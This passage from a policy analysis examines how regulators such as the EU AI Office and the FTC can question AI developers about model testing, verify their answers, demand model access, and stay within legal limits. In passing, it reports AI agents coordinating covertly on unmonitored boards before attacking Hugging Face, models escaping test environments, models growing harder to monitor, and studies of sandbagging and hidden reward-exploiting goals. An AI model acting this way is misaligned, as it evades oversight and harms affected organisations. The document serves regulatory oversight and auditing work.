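For an internal deployment, the company would base its answers to questions 3, 7 and 12 on the decision to let staff use the model. If nobody made that decision, the company should answer "none", which is itself informative.

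Questions 2 and 7 are meant to be read together. Suppose an evaluator had an early checkpoint for twenty days and the released version for two. A company could report this as 22 days of external testing, but the schedule records two days for the released version and lists the other twenty separately. Officials can then judge from the differences between the versions whether the earlier testing was still valuable.

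Question 8 needs several boxes because a single "yes" to "external evaluation" wouldn't show how much access the evaluator had or how much control the developer had over the report. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR also received written answers about key safety claims. But, as with GPT-5, OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, and it had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone.

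In question 9, "could not rule out" is a separate answer because companies sometimes apply a threshold's safeguards as a precaution. If officials counted only thresholds a company was sure its model had reached, a cautious company would look the same as one that had tested too little to know.

Officials should read the number of exceptions reported in question 10 alongside the company's safety framework. A framework that requires little will rarely need exceptions, so a strict developer may well report more than a lax one. An answer to question 11 that nobody stopped a deployment is also ambiguous, because the company may have had no reason to stop one or the people with doubts may have lacked the power. The question therefore covers objections and authority as well as the final outcome.

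### Standard questions against open ones

The strictest version of this schedule would omit question 12. Fixed questions treat every company alike and leave lawyers less room to give general assurances. Officials can also ask them again a year later and see what has changed.

A standard template can lead companies to test only what officials ask about. ISED considers templates useful but warns that overly rigid ones may encourage gaming. There is some evidence that companies game measures they know in advance. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on AI companies testing several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. They also mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. These cases involve tests, not questionnaires, so they make the risk plausible but don't show how large it is.

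The risk also depends on the question. The template helps if developers give evaluators more time because a regulator counts the days. It does harm when a company can improve its answer without improving its testing, for example by giving an evaluator thirty days with a heavily restricted version of the model. Asking about both days and access makes that harder. Naming particular tests in a question is riskier, because companies may treat the list as complete. Question 6 therefore asks for the company's own plan, which also lets officials see which dangers the company did not think of.

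An open question can bring in evidence that nobody anticipated. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Because its own estimate of the model's time horizon was so uncertain, METR based this conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. An inquiry limited to that estimate would have collected the least reliable part of the evidence and missed the reasons for the conclusion.

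Open answers are slow to read and hard to compare, and a company can fill them with whatever flatters it. If most of the questions were open, officials would be back to comparing ten essays. With about ten recipients, though, they can manage one open answer per version. They could keep most of the fixed questions the same every year and replace two or three without notice, so that companies can't prepare for the whole list. But officials would then be unable to track trends on the replaced questions, and some companies won't have kept the records needed to answer the new ones.

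Testing the questions before sending them out would catch many of the ambiguities. McCaslin and colleagues had five people use a nearly final version of STREAM to score the same two reports, then clarified the wording based on their feedback. A regulator could have several officials fill in as much of the schedule as possible from the same published system card. If their answers to a question differ, ten companies would probably interpret it differently too.

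## Checking whether the answers are true

A developer can answer every question in an inquiry honestly and still mislead officials. It may attach the test reports that supported its decision but leave out awkward messages from a chat channel that nobody searched. It may use a term such as "evaluated" without defining it. It may report test results from a checkpoint that it trained further before release.

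The developer also may not know the truth, as Virkkunen acknowledged in remarks reported by ECO. OpenAI's agents had coordinated on undetected message boards for months before attacking Hugging Face, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). If a regulator had asked OpenAI in June whether its agents communicated outside approved channels, the company could have answered "no" in good faith.

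Officials also can't call a claim false until they know what it means. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions that developers partly set. Developers decide, for example, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible but still leave them to developers.

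### Comparing answers and reading records

Checking takes the least work when officials start with documents they already have. They can compare an answer with the system card, the safety framework, investor filings and, in the EU, the model reports that signatories of the Code of Practice give the AI Office. If the system card names four external evaluators and the answer lists three, the developer has to explain the difference. Officials can also compare answers from companies that share a supplier. For example, Irregular's customers should give similar dates for learning of the fault in its test environment.

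Comparing a company's answers with its system card takes a few days, but it reveals only contradictions between the two. Lawyers often base the answers on the card, so a mistake in the card will reappear in the answers and the comparison won't reveal it.

Records that staff made at the time are harder to change to fit a later account. Officials should ask for the original files with their edit histories, not copies made for the inquiry. If an approval memo dated 3 June cites a test that finished on 9 June, someone changed the memo later or wrote down the wrong date. Test logs are especially useful because software writes them automatically. If the software numbers its runs consecutively and the company hands over runs 1 to 400 and 431 to 900, officials can ask what happened in runs 401 to 430.

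Officials can't read every transcript, and a random sample is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. An official who read 300 of Anthropic's 141,000 test transcripts at random would have had only a 0.6% chance of seeing any of the three intrusions into real systems. For a 95% chance, the official would have had to read about 89,000 transcripts, or 63% of the total.

Finding rare incidents therefore requires an automated search of all the runs, and officials have to check how well the search works. They could hide twenty transcripts of known escapes among the developer's own. If the developer's search finds fifteen, it probably misses about a quarter of similar incidents. It could still miss every incident of a kind the officials didn't plant.

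Transcripts may also become less informative. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The European Commission says the scientific panel had discussed the same subject at its special meeting in October. If a model's written reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing, even a complete transcript may not explain why the model left its test environment.

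### Evidence from outside the developer

An external evaluator has its own record of when it received a model, which version it was and what it was not allowed to do. This record is a good check on a developer's claims about external testing. But the evaluator may hope for another contract, and its confidentiality agreement may stop it from talking. A regulator should therefore ask developers to let their evaluators speak freely to officials. The AI Office needs this permission more than the FTC does because Article 91 covers only developers.

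Cloud providers know when a developer rented computing power and how much it used. Officials can use this to check the claimed date of a training run, or whether a supposedly large test could have taken place. Network records may also show a connection from a test environment to the internet, though not necessarily what the model was doing. A developer like Google, which has its own data centres, may have no independent cloud provider for officials to ask.

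Uuk reports that several groups and researchers, including The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Third parties affected by an incident may have evidence that the developer lacks. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated through RubyGems, a platform where programmers share code, before the attack on Hugging Face. RubyGems may therefore have logs that OpenAI cannot edit or delete. But victims, like developers, can be unaware of an incident, as two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases were.

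### Whistleblowers and testimony

An employee can tell officials about a test or an objection that is missing from the documents the officials have received. The AI Office has a channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers and another for companies that build products on their models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that submissions are confidential.

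One person's account can be mistaken or partial, so officials should use it to find records. If an engineer reports that a manager waived a test in May, officials can ask for all waivers from April to June, since a request for that single waiver might reveal who had talked.

Whistleblower laws may not protect the people who know most about a developer's safety practices. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, but an engineer in San Francisco would have trouble relying on it against an American employer. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list foreign regulators.

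Testimony is slower and more expensive because each witness needs preparation and usually a lawyer. Unlike written answers, it lets officials follow up at once on a vague reply and question two engineers separately about the same meeting. The FTC has already demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviews, so a developer might dispute whether its staff have to attend.

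### Access to the model under the AI Act

The most expensive check is to test the model again. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to do this to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. When it investigates systemic risks, the Office doesn't have to send questions first. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes.

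In both situations the AI Office must consult the Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its consent. As under Article 91, the Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and its request must state the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.

The detailed rules are in Articles 2 to 4 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026. The table lists the forms of access the Commission can ask for, with examples of what each could help officials check.

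| Form of access | What officials could check |
|---|---|
| API (a connection through which software sends the model requests) | Whether the model performs as the developer reported |
| Internal access, up to and beyond what employees have | How the model behaves with its safeguards off |
| Source code | How the software around the model works, including any filters |
| Model weights | Whether the version is the right one, and what it can do after further training |
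| Hosting infrastructure | Which version is running and what it can connect to |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | What happens inside the model as it answers |

The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify asking for the weights to check a chatbot's tone. But the developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and volumes for access. Otherwise, a developer could grant access but allow so few requests a minute that a test of long tasks would take months.

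The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access, as far as needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise a developer could read the test questions and adjust the model to them, or work out what officials suspect. Officials then need complete logs of their own, because nobody else will be able to reconstruct the test if the developer disputes the result.

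The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any developer, whether the expert had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months, and whether the Commission has appointed the expert before. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert.

The Commission can select experts through an open call, keep a standing list, use public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Panel members must declare their interests and must not have contracts with developers that could affect their independence. The pool of qualified people is small. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the panel and co-founded Apollo Research, which OpenAI has named as one of its external testers. If a panel member carries out an evaluation, the Commission must check whether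 this conflicts with the member's current work for the panel. A developer may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

The EU's experience with voluntary access shows why a compulsory deadline matters. In late May 2026, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg reported that the two sides argued for months over the type and scope of access. By the time ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, that ENISA didn't get. Under Article 92, the Commission could have specified which version to provide and by when. It could not have lifted the White House's restrictions on foreign access to the model, which were also an obstacle.

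The Commission had apparently not used Article 92 by early December 2026. According to etailment, it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. If the courts accept the broad reading of the research exemption, the Commission may also be unable to demand access to a prototype that never reached the market.

### What a repeated test can show about an earlier one

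A new test shows what a particular version of a model can do now, under the settings officials chose. If the result differs greatly from the one the developer reported, the developer has to explain why. It may have tested a different version, counted the scores differently or made the figure up.

A gap between the developer's score and the officials' score can also have innocent explanations. If a developer reports 83 correct answers out of 100 and officials get 74 on a fresh set of similar questions, the gap could be chance. If each test had 1,000 questions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the same nine-point percentage gap. Officials may also get a higher score just by using more computing power, as AISI's hacking tests showed, which doesn't mean the developer misreported its own result.

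A matching result doesn't prove that the developer ran its test before release, because it could have run the test after receiving the regulator's letter. A new test also can't show whether the decision-makers saw the original results or how many days an evaluator had, so officials need the records. They also need the old version of the model and its safeguards, because the developer may have changed either several times since release.

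Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, studied how to tell whether a service is running the model version it claims to run. They compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave measurably different answers. In trials with deliberately altered models, the method typically detected the change about 77% of the time with an average of ten answers per prompt. A detected difference isn't proof of deception, since a service may compress a model to save money. This comparison was possible because Llama's weights are public. For a closed model, officials would need the developer to supply a trusted reference copy.

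More access can also reveal behaviour that ordinary questions miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the goal had three days to investigate. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send requests to the model did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, and because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the experiment can't show which mattered.

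A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team could not reliably identify those models, even by examining their internal workings. Further training on a single correct example consistently brought out the hidden abilities, but sometimes improved the honest models as well. A regulator using this method could therefore accuse a developer wrongly, although it would get a better estimate of what the model can do. It would also need access to train the model, which an ordinary API may not allow.

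### How much proof each use of the evidence needs

A regulator describing a practice mainly needs to attribute it correctly. "Eight of ten developers reported testing models before internal use" is accurate even if one of the eight exaggerated. Officials should also say which answers they checked against records, because readers will otherwise assume they checked all of them.

Guidance needs more evidence because companies will spend money to follow it. Before recommending a practice, the regulator should have records from several developers showing that the practice catches faults, and ideally some showing what happens without it. The regulator doesn't need to be certain about any one company, and it can correct the guidance later.

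To fine a developer, the Commission must prove that the Act applied to a particular model at the time, that the developer breached a duty, and that it did so intentionally or negligently. In competition cases, the EU courts require precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of the doubt. They would probably do the same under the AI Act, since its fines are also heavy. The Commission needs less evidence to order urgent interim measures, for which a prima facie finding is enough. In the US, the FTC generally has to convince a federal judge that its account is more likely true than not.

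A pattern across companies can't prove what any one of them did. Suppose records show that staff at eight of ten developers used new models before anyone had tested them, and a ninth developer has lost its records. The ninth probably did the same, but it may have tested its models first. The Commission could examine why the records are missing, but it could not treat the other eight companies' conduct as proof.

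A shared failure can help a company's defence. All four of Irregular's customers could argue that they relied on a specialist, as other careful companies did. To prove negligence, the Commission would need evidence specific to one customer, such as an engineer's warning that a manager ignored. A company that differs from the rest isn't necessarily at fault either. The only company that used no external evaluators may have qualified for an exception in the Code of Practice.

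### Keeping the records

None of these checks works if the developer has deleted the evidence. Under the AI Act, the EU representative of a foreign developer must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. That documentation describes how the developer tested the model, but the duty to keep it doesn't clearly extend to every transcript, chat message or draft memo. The duty also depends on release, so it may not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

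A regulator should therefore tell developers to preserve their records before it sends the questions, or with them. The instruction should list test logs, scoring code, approval minutes, access logs and the exact versions tested, and tell companies to switch off automatic deletion. In the US, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Article 91 gives the AI Office no separate power to order preservation, so it would have to rely on the documentation duties and on fines for incomplete answers. Those fines are a weak deterrent once a company can truthfully say the files are gone.

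Text costs little to store, though developers may object to the expense. If each of Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts took up five megabytes, they would all fit on a one-terabyte disk. Old model versions and copies of test environments take far more space, so a regulator could limit the storage requirement to versions that went into use and environments for tests that influenced a decision.

### The staff and skills a regulator needs

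When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Office's compliance and safety units together had 71 staff, according to Politis. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the safety unit in July. A September report in the New York Times, cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, put the number at about 40. Pisonero Hernández reported that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

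AP wrote that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the roughly 40 posts that, according to Politis, the Commission expects to become available during 2027. If so, the new staff would have been little help with the first round of answers.

That round is a lot of work for a unit this size. If ten developers answered twelve questions about each of five models, officials would receive 600 answers with records attached. At one working day per answer, thirty people would need a month to read and compare them before testing anything.

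The work also requires engineers to rerun tests and read scoring code, statisticians to judge whether two results really differ, investigators to recognise altered files, and lawyers to turn the findings into a case. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the safety unit recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI, but that the office had difficulty filling senior posts, including that of lead scientific adviser. Alessandro Abate of Oxford has since taken that post, and the European Commission says he will support the testing and evaluation of models, among other work.

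The AI Office also buys expertise. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help with assessing systemic risks, in six lots covering subjects such as cybersecurity and loss of control, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Under one of the resulting contracts, described in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the research organisation FAR.AI will lead a group that supplies the office with benchmarks and assessments of leading models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The office still needs enough staff of its own to judge whether contractors' results are sound.

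The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is more than double the 71 staff in the two units. Martino Lena writes that Hungary has proposed that the EU place safety teams inside the leading developers. Such teams could see records as developers create them, but placing three people at each of ten companies would take about three-quarters of the current safety unit's staff.

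## Legal limits on what a regulator may demand

Even a well-designed inquiry can stall if a company persuades a judge that a question exceeds the regulator's powers. No court appears to have ruled on a request about AI testing, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about salt, natural gas, cement and social media. Judges in these cases mostly gave regulators wide discretion, but the European Commission lost one case because it explained too little about what it was looking for. The FTC lost the early rulings in another because judges thought it was probably punishing a critic.

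### Authority, definiteness and relevance in US law

The leading American case concerns the same power the FTC uses for 6(b) studies. The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and a trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and the producers had reported that they complied. In September 1947, about four years later, the agency ordered new reports within thirty days, with prices and terms of sale going back to January 1944. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, replying that they had already reported and that they doubted the FTC could ask again. The government sued for the reports and for $100 a day from each company.

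Two lower courts sided with the companies, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). It held that an agency's demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant". A question about how a developer tests its models meets the first condition if testing is part of the company's business practices, which the FTC may study. It meets the second if the company can tell which tests the FTC means, and the third if the answer bears on the subject of the inquiry.

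The salt companies complained of a "fishing expedition" because the FTC had not accused them of anything. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that they were right, but still ruled against them. It compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that the law is not being broken. A request prompted only by "official curiosity" would still be legitimate, because agencies may check that companies are obeying the law. The FTC can therefore question a developer about its tests without suspecting it of anything.

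The Court also rejected the objection that the FTC had never used its power in this way. An agency doesn't lose a power by leaving it unused, so a developer gains little by pointing out that no earlier 6(b) study examined the testing of AI models. The Court found nothing in the Act to stop the FTC from using special reports in enforcement, so a developer can't assume that its answers to a study will be kept out of a later case.

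An agency's power to demand information has limits, though the U.S. Supreme Court declined to define them. An inquiry can exceed that power by being too sweeping and too unrelated to its subject. One of the salt companies warned that the FTC might next require carmakers to file cars with their reports, and the Court replied that the FTC's power did not extend nearly that far. A developer could cite that reply if the FTC demanded model weights as part of a 6(b) report, because the weights are the product itself, not a report about it.

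### Burden, and how a company contests a demand

The main American case on burden is *FTC v. Texaco*, which the full federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1977. The FTC was investigating whether gas producers had understated their reserves and demanded their internal records. The producers objected to the breadth and cost of the demands, but the court enforced them. It held that a company under investigation must expect some burden, and that a judge should step in only if the company proves that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations. Until it files a complaint, the FTC also doesn't need a narrow theory of the case, so judges measure relevance against the general purpose of the investigation.

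Large developers will find it hard to show that a request is too burdensome. A request that occupied forty engineers for two weeks would be expensive for a company with several thousand employees, but would hardly stop its business. At a start-up with fifty employees, the same request might delay the next model, and a judge could reasonably find it too burdensome. Officials can avoid the dispute by letting the smaller company submit a sample or answer later.

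A company that objects to the burden of a demand should do so early and with figures. Morton Salt and International Salt had never asked the FTC to narrow its order, and the Court would not accept their claims about cost without evidence. Under the FTC's rules, a company must discuss its objections with staff before it files a petition to limit or quash the demand. The petition is due within twenty days of receiving the demand, or by the deadline for answers if that is sooner. Filing it suspends the deadline for the disputed parts, and the commissioners are supposed to rule within forty days. Petitions and rulings normally become public, so a company that is about to sell shares may prefer to negotiate privately.

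If the dispute reaches a court, the judge can enforce, narrow or reject the demand. The salt companies feared that the government would delay its lawsuit while ruinous penalties accumulated. The Court was "not prepared to say that courts would be powerless" in such a case.

The current investigation would probably pass most of these tests. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency is looking into potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Questions about marketing claims and about safeguards against escaping agents fit that purpose. The demands are more than fifty pages each, but length alone does not invalidate them. A company would have to show which questions are irrelevant or what it would cost to answer them.

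### A stated purpose in EU law

EU judges put more weight on the regulator's explanation. In March 2011, as part of a cartel investigation, the European Commission sent the German company HeidelbergCement a 94-page questionnaire covering transactions in twelve countries over ten years. HeidelbergCement had twelve weeks to answer ten sets of questions and two weeks to answer another set, on contacts and meetings. The Commission refused its request for eighteen more weeks.

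The Commission described its suspicions in a few lines, listing import restrictions, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices relating thereto" in the markets for cement and related products. The General Court, a lower EU court, criticised this wording but thought it only just clear enough. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling and annulled the Commission's decision.

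The Court starts from the rule that the Commission may demand only necessary information. Whether information is necessary depends on what the Commission wants it for. If the stated purpose is vague, the company can't tell whether it has to answer, and a judge can't check. The Commission must clearly state what it suspects, but it doesn't have to reveal its evidence or present a full legal analysis.

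The timing also counted against the Commission, which had been investigating for more than two years and could have described its suspicions more precisely by then (Competition Policy International, 2016). Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation* concludes that the precision required depends partly on the stage of the investigation. By this logic, the AI Office could explain its first general round of questions fairly briefly, but its later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic needed more explanation because both companies had already told officials about their incidents.

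It is still uncertain how long a questionnaire may be. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's cement judgments* (2016) points out that the judges did not directly fault the Commission for the burden. Buzzi Unicem, another cement company, also objected that the request was disproportionate. Wahl (2015), an adviser to the Court, examined that objection in *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*, but the judges decided the case, like HeidelbergCement's, on the Commission's stated reasons for the request.

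The ruling came five years after the questionnaire, and by then the Commission had dropped the investigation for lack of conclusive evidence. A lawsuit in the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend the decision it challenges. A developer that sues over an AI Act decision would therefore usually have to answer before the court rules, unless a judge grants interim relief.

### Search terms and private documents

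In 2020 the Commission ordered Meta to hand over every document handled by three of its managers that contained certain phrases. The phrases included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and Meta faced a possible fine of €8 million a day, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request to hand over* (2023). Phrases this common turn up in messages about almost anything, including employees' private lives.

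Meta won a limited safeguard early on. After a judge issued an interim order, the Commission amended its decision so that it protected documents that contained sensitive personal data and had no link to Meta's business. CDE Almería explains that these documents could go on the investigation file only after being examined in a virtual data room. There, a few officials look through the documents with the company's lawyers present and keep only the relevant ones.

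Meta lost the rest of its case in May 2023. The company had not shown that the request went beyond what was necessary, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023). Under the test as Alessi (2026) summarises it, a request is sufficiently connected to a suspected infringement if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when making it, that the information might help. Documents that turn out to be useless don't make the request unlawful.

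In its appeal, Meta argues that the request's search terms were so broad that they were bound to catch mostly irrelevant documents. It also objects that the General Court refused to assess whether the request as a whole was necessary, according to EUR-Lex. If the General Court's approach stands, a company has to explain what is wrong with each search term it disputes, which takes much more work than objecting to the whole request.

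Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the higher court, recommended dismissing this appeal and a parallel one (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). His opinion isn't binding, but judges usually follow such recommendations (Foo, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands for Facebook*, 2026). The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

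The AI Office could use the same method to find objections that no one recorded in a formal memo. It could name the five people who decided on a release and ask for their messages from the month before that contain the model's internal name. This search would be easier to defend than the one in Meta's case, because few private messages mention a model's internal name. Some of the messages it found would still concern a colleague's health or a job application, and the company's lawyers could point these out in a data room.

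### Admissions and legal advice

In the EU, the European Commission may not make a company give an answer that amounts to admitting an infringement. The Court of Justice set this limit in 1989, after Orkem, a French chemical company, challenged the Commission's questions about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court held that the Commission may still demand facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement. It accepted questions about meetings and who attended them, but struck out questions about the aim of the companies' price measures.

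A regulator can usually comply with the *Orkem* rule in an AI inquiry by asking for facts, such as "On which dates did you test this model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks?" A developer could object to "Why did you fail to assess the risk of escape, as Article 55 requires?" because answering would mean admitting a breach. The rule doesn't protect existing records, so a developer would have to hand over a message in which an engineer said that the team had skipped a required test. A questionnaire that relies on existing records is therefore less open to this objection than one that requires new explanations.

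American companies lack even this protection, because corporations have no constitutional immunity from self-incrimination, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in the salt case. Their employees do have it as individuals. An Anthropic executive could refuse to answer an FTC question if the answer might lead to a criminal charge against them, but could not withhold the company's files for the same reason. In the EU, individuals who themselves face a punitive fine also have a fuller right to silence than companies.

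Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, is wider in the United States than in the EU. In the United States, it covers communications with a company's in-house lawyers as well as with outside firms. The EU courts protect only communications that concern the client's rights of defence and involve an independent lawyer qualified in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), they confirmed that this excludes communications with in-house lawyers, even those who belong to a bar.

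This difference could matter in an inquiry into release decisions. Suppose a developer's in-house lawyer in San Francisco writes a memo on whether releasing a model would break the AI Act. The developer could probably withhold the memo from the FTC, but would have only a weak claim to withhold it from the European Commission. Neither system protects ordinary business records just because someone copied them to a lawyer. If a release approval contains two paragraphs of legal advice, the company should black out those paragraphs and hand over the rest.

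### Why competition rulings may apply to the AI Act

*Morton Salt* and *Texaco* define the FTC's powers, so they apply to any industry the agency studies. The European rulings are a less certain guide because *HeidelbergCement*, *Meta*, *Orkem* and *Akzo Nobel* were all competition cases, and no court has yet interpreted Article 91 of the AI Act.

There are good reasons to expect similar rules for AI developers. Article 91 also limits requests for additional information to what is necessary and requires the Commission to state their legal basis and purpose. The duty to give reasons comes from the EU treaties and binds the Commission in every field. The ban on forced admissions and the protection of legal advice rest on the right of defence, a general principle of EU law. A developer facing a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover needs that right as much as a company under a competition investigation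 does.

The main difference is that a competition request normally concerns a suspected infringement, whereas the AI Office may ask questions to check compliance and so may have no suspicion to state. A court might therefore accept a purpose such as "to assess whether providers evaluate their systemic-risk models as Article 55 requires". A developer could reply that the stated purpose matters even more when no suspicion limits the questions, so judges should read it strictly. The safest course for the AI Office is to name the duty behind each group of questions.

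### Free speech

In the United States, companies can also object that the government is forcing them to speak. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general on how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The attorney general would publish the reports. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court ruled that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The judges thought the law made companies take positions on controversial subjects, using categories the state had chosen. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

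A requirement to answer a regulator confidentially is easier to defend than a requirement to publish a statement, but confidentiality may not be enough. A few weeks before the ruling on X, the same appeals court considered another California law that required online services to write reports on the risk that children would see harmful content. The state argued that the reports would stay confidential, but the court said the First Amendment still applied because the law forced companies to form an opinion and write it down.

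The legal risk of a question therefore depends on its content as well as on who will read the answer. Few people would call the date of a test, or the number of days an evaluator had with a model, a controversial opinion. A demand that a developer define "harmful manipulation" and explain why it permits certain political content is closer to the California cases. A regulator can reduce the risk by asking which definition the developer already uses and attaching no official view to the answer.

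The First Amendment also bars officials from punishing a company or group for what it has said. Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported in 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand. The agency's requests included "all analyses or studies" on digital advertising that the group had conducted, sponsored or commissioned, the data and code behind them, and the group's regular budgets, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025).

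Media Matters sued without waiting for the FTC to enforce the demand. In August 2025 a judge blocked the demand, finding that the group could probably prove that the FTC would not have sent it without a wish to retaliate (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). In October the appeals court declined to suspend that order while it considered the case (Yale Journal on Regulation, *D.C. Circuit Review*).

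The FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026. It told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issues, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that within a week the agency had also dropped similar demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. Media Matters objected to letting the agency leave the case so easily. On 4 May, Media Matters (2026) announced a settlement. By its own account, the FTC promised never to send it a substantially similar demand and confirmed that Media Matters was not a target.

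Media Matters clearly won, but the case is a weaker precedent because the appeals court never gave a final ruling on the injunction. The case also left open whether the FTC could investigate a non-profit at all, a question Media Matters had raised and METR might raise too.

Other companies may now find it easier to sue before a regulator enforces a demand. In spring 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* for a pregnancy centre that had objected to a state subpoena. Media Matters argued that the ruling supported a court's power to block an FTC subpoena before enforcement (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, adds that *Axon v. FTC* (2023) leaves courts able to hear constitutional challenges of this kind. That reading is plausible but goes beyond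 the facts of *Axon*, which concerned the FTC's in-house trials, not its demands for documents.

To win a similar case, Anthropic would have to identify a statement it had made and show that the FTC would not have sent its demand without it. This is difficult because the FTC sent OpenAI a comparable demand. An official's hostile public statement about Anthropic would help the company, as would evidence that the FTC had not sent a demand to another developer with similar incidents. A complaint about the number of questions would not prove retaliation.

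### Companies, records and models out of reach

A company can't usually avoid a lawful demand by storing its files abroad. American courts ask whether the company controls the documents, wherever they are. OpenAI would therefore have to produce test records kept at an office in London if its American headquarters could obtain them.

Regulators have more difficulty compelling a company that has no presence in the country. In 1980 an American appeals court held that the FTC could not serve a subpoena on the French company Saint-Gobain by registered mail in France. The FTC Act now lets the agency serve civil investigative demands abroad, by the methods used in international lawsuits. An American court still needs jurisdiction over the company to enforce a demand, and even then the court can do little against a Chinese developer with no American staff or assets.

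The Commission often addresses its demands to subsidiaries in the EU. It sent the cement questionnaire to HeidelbergCement and its EU subsidiaries, and the Facebook requests to Meta's Irish company. Under the AI Act, it can also write to the representative that a non-EU developer must appoint. A representative who believes the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why. The resignation would warn officials but would not give them the test transcripts.

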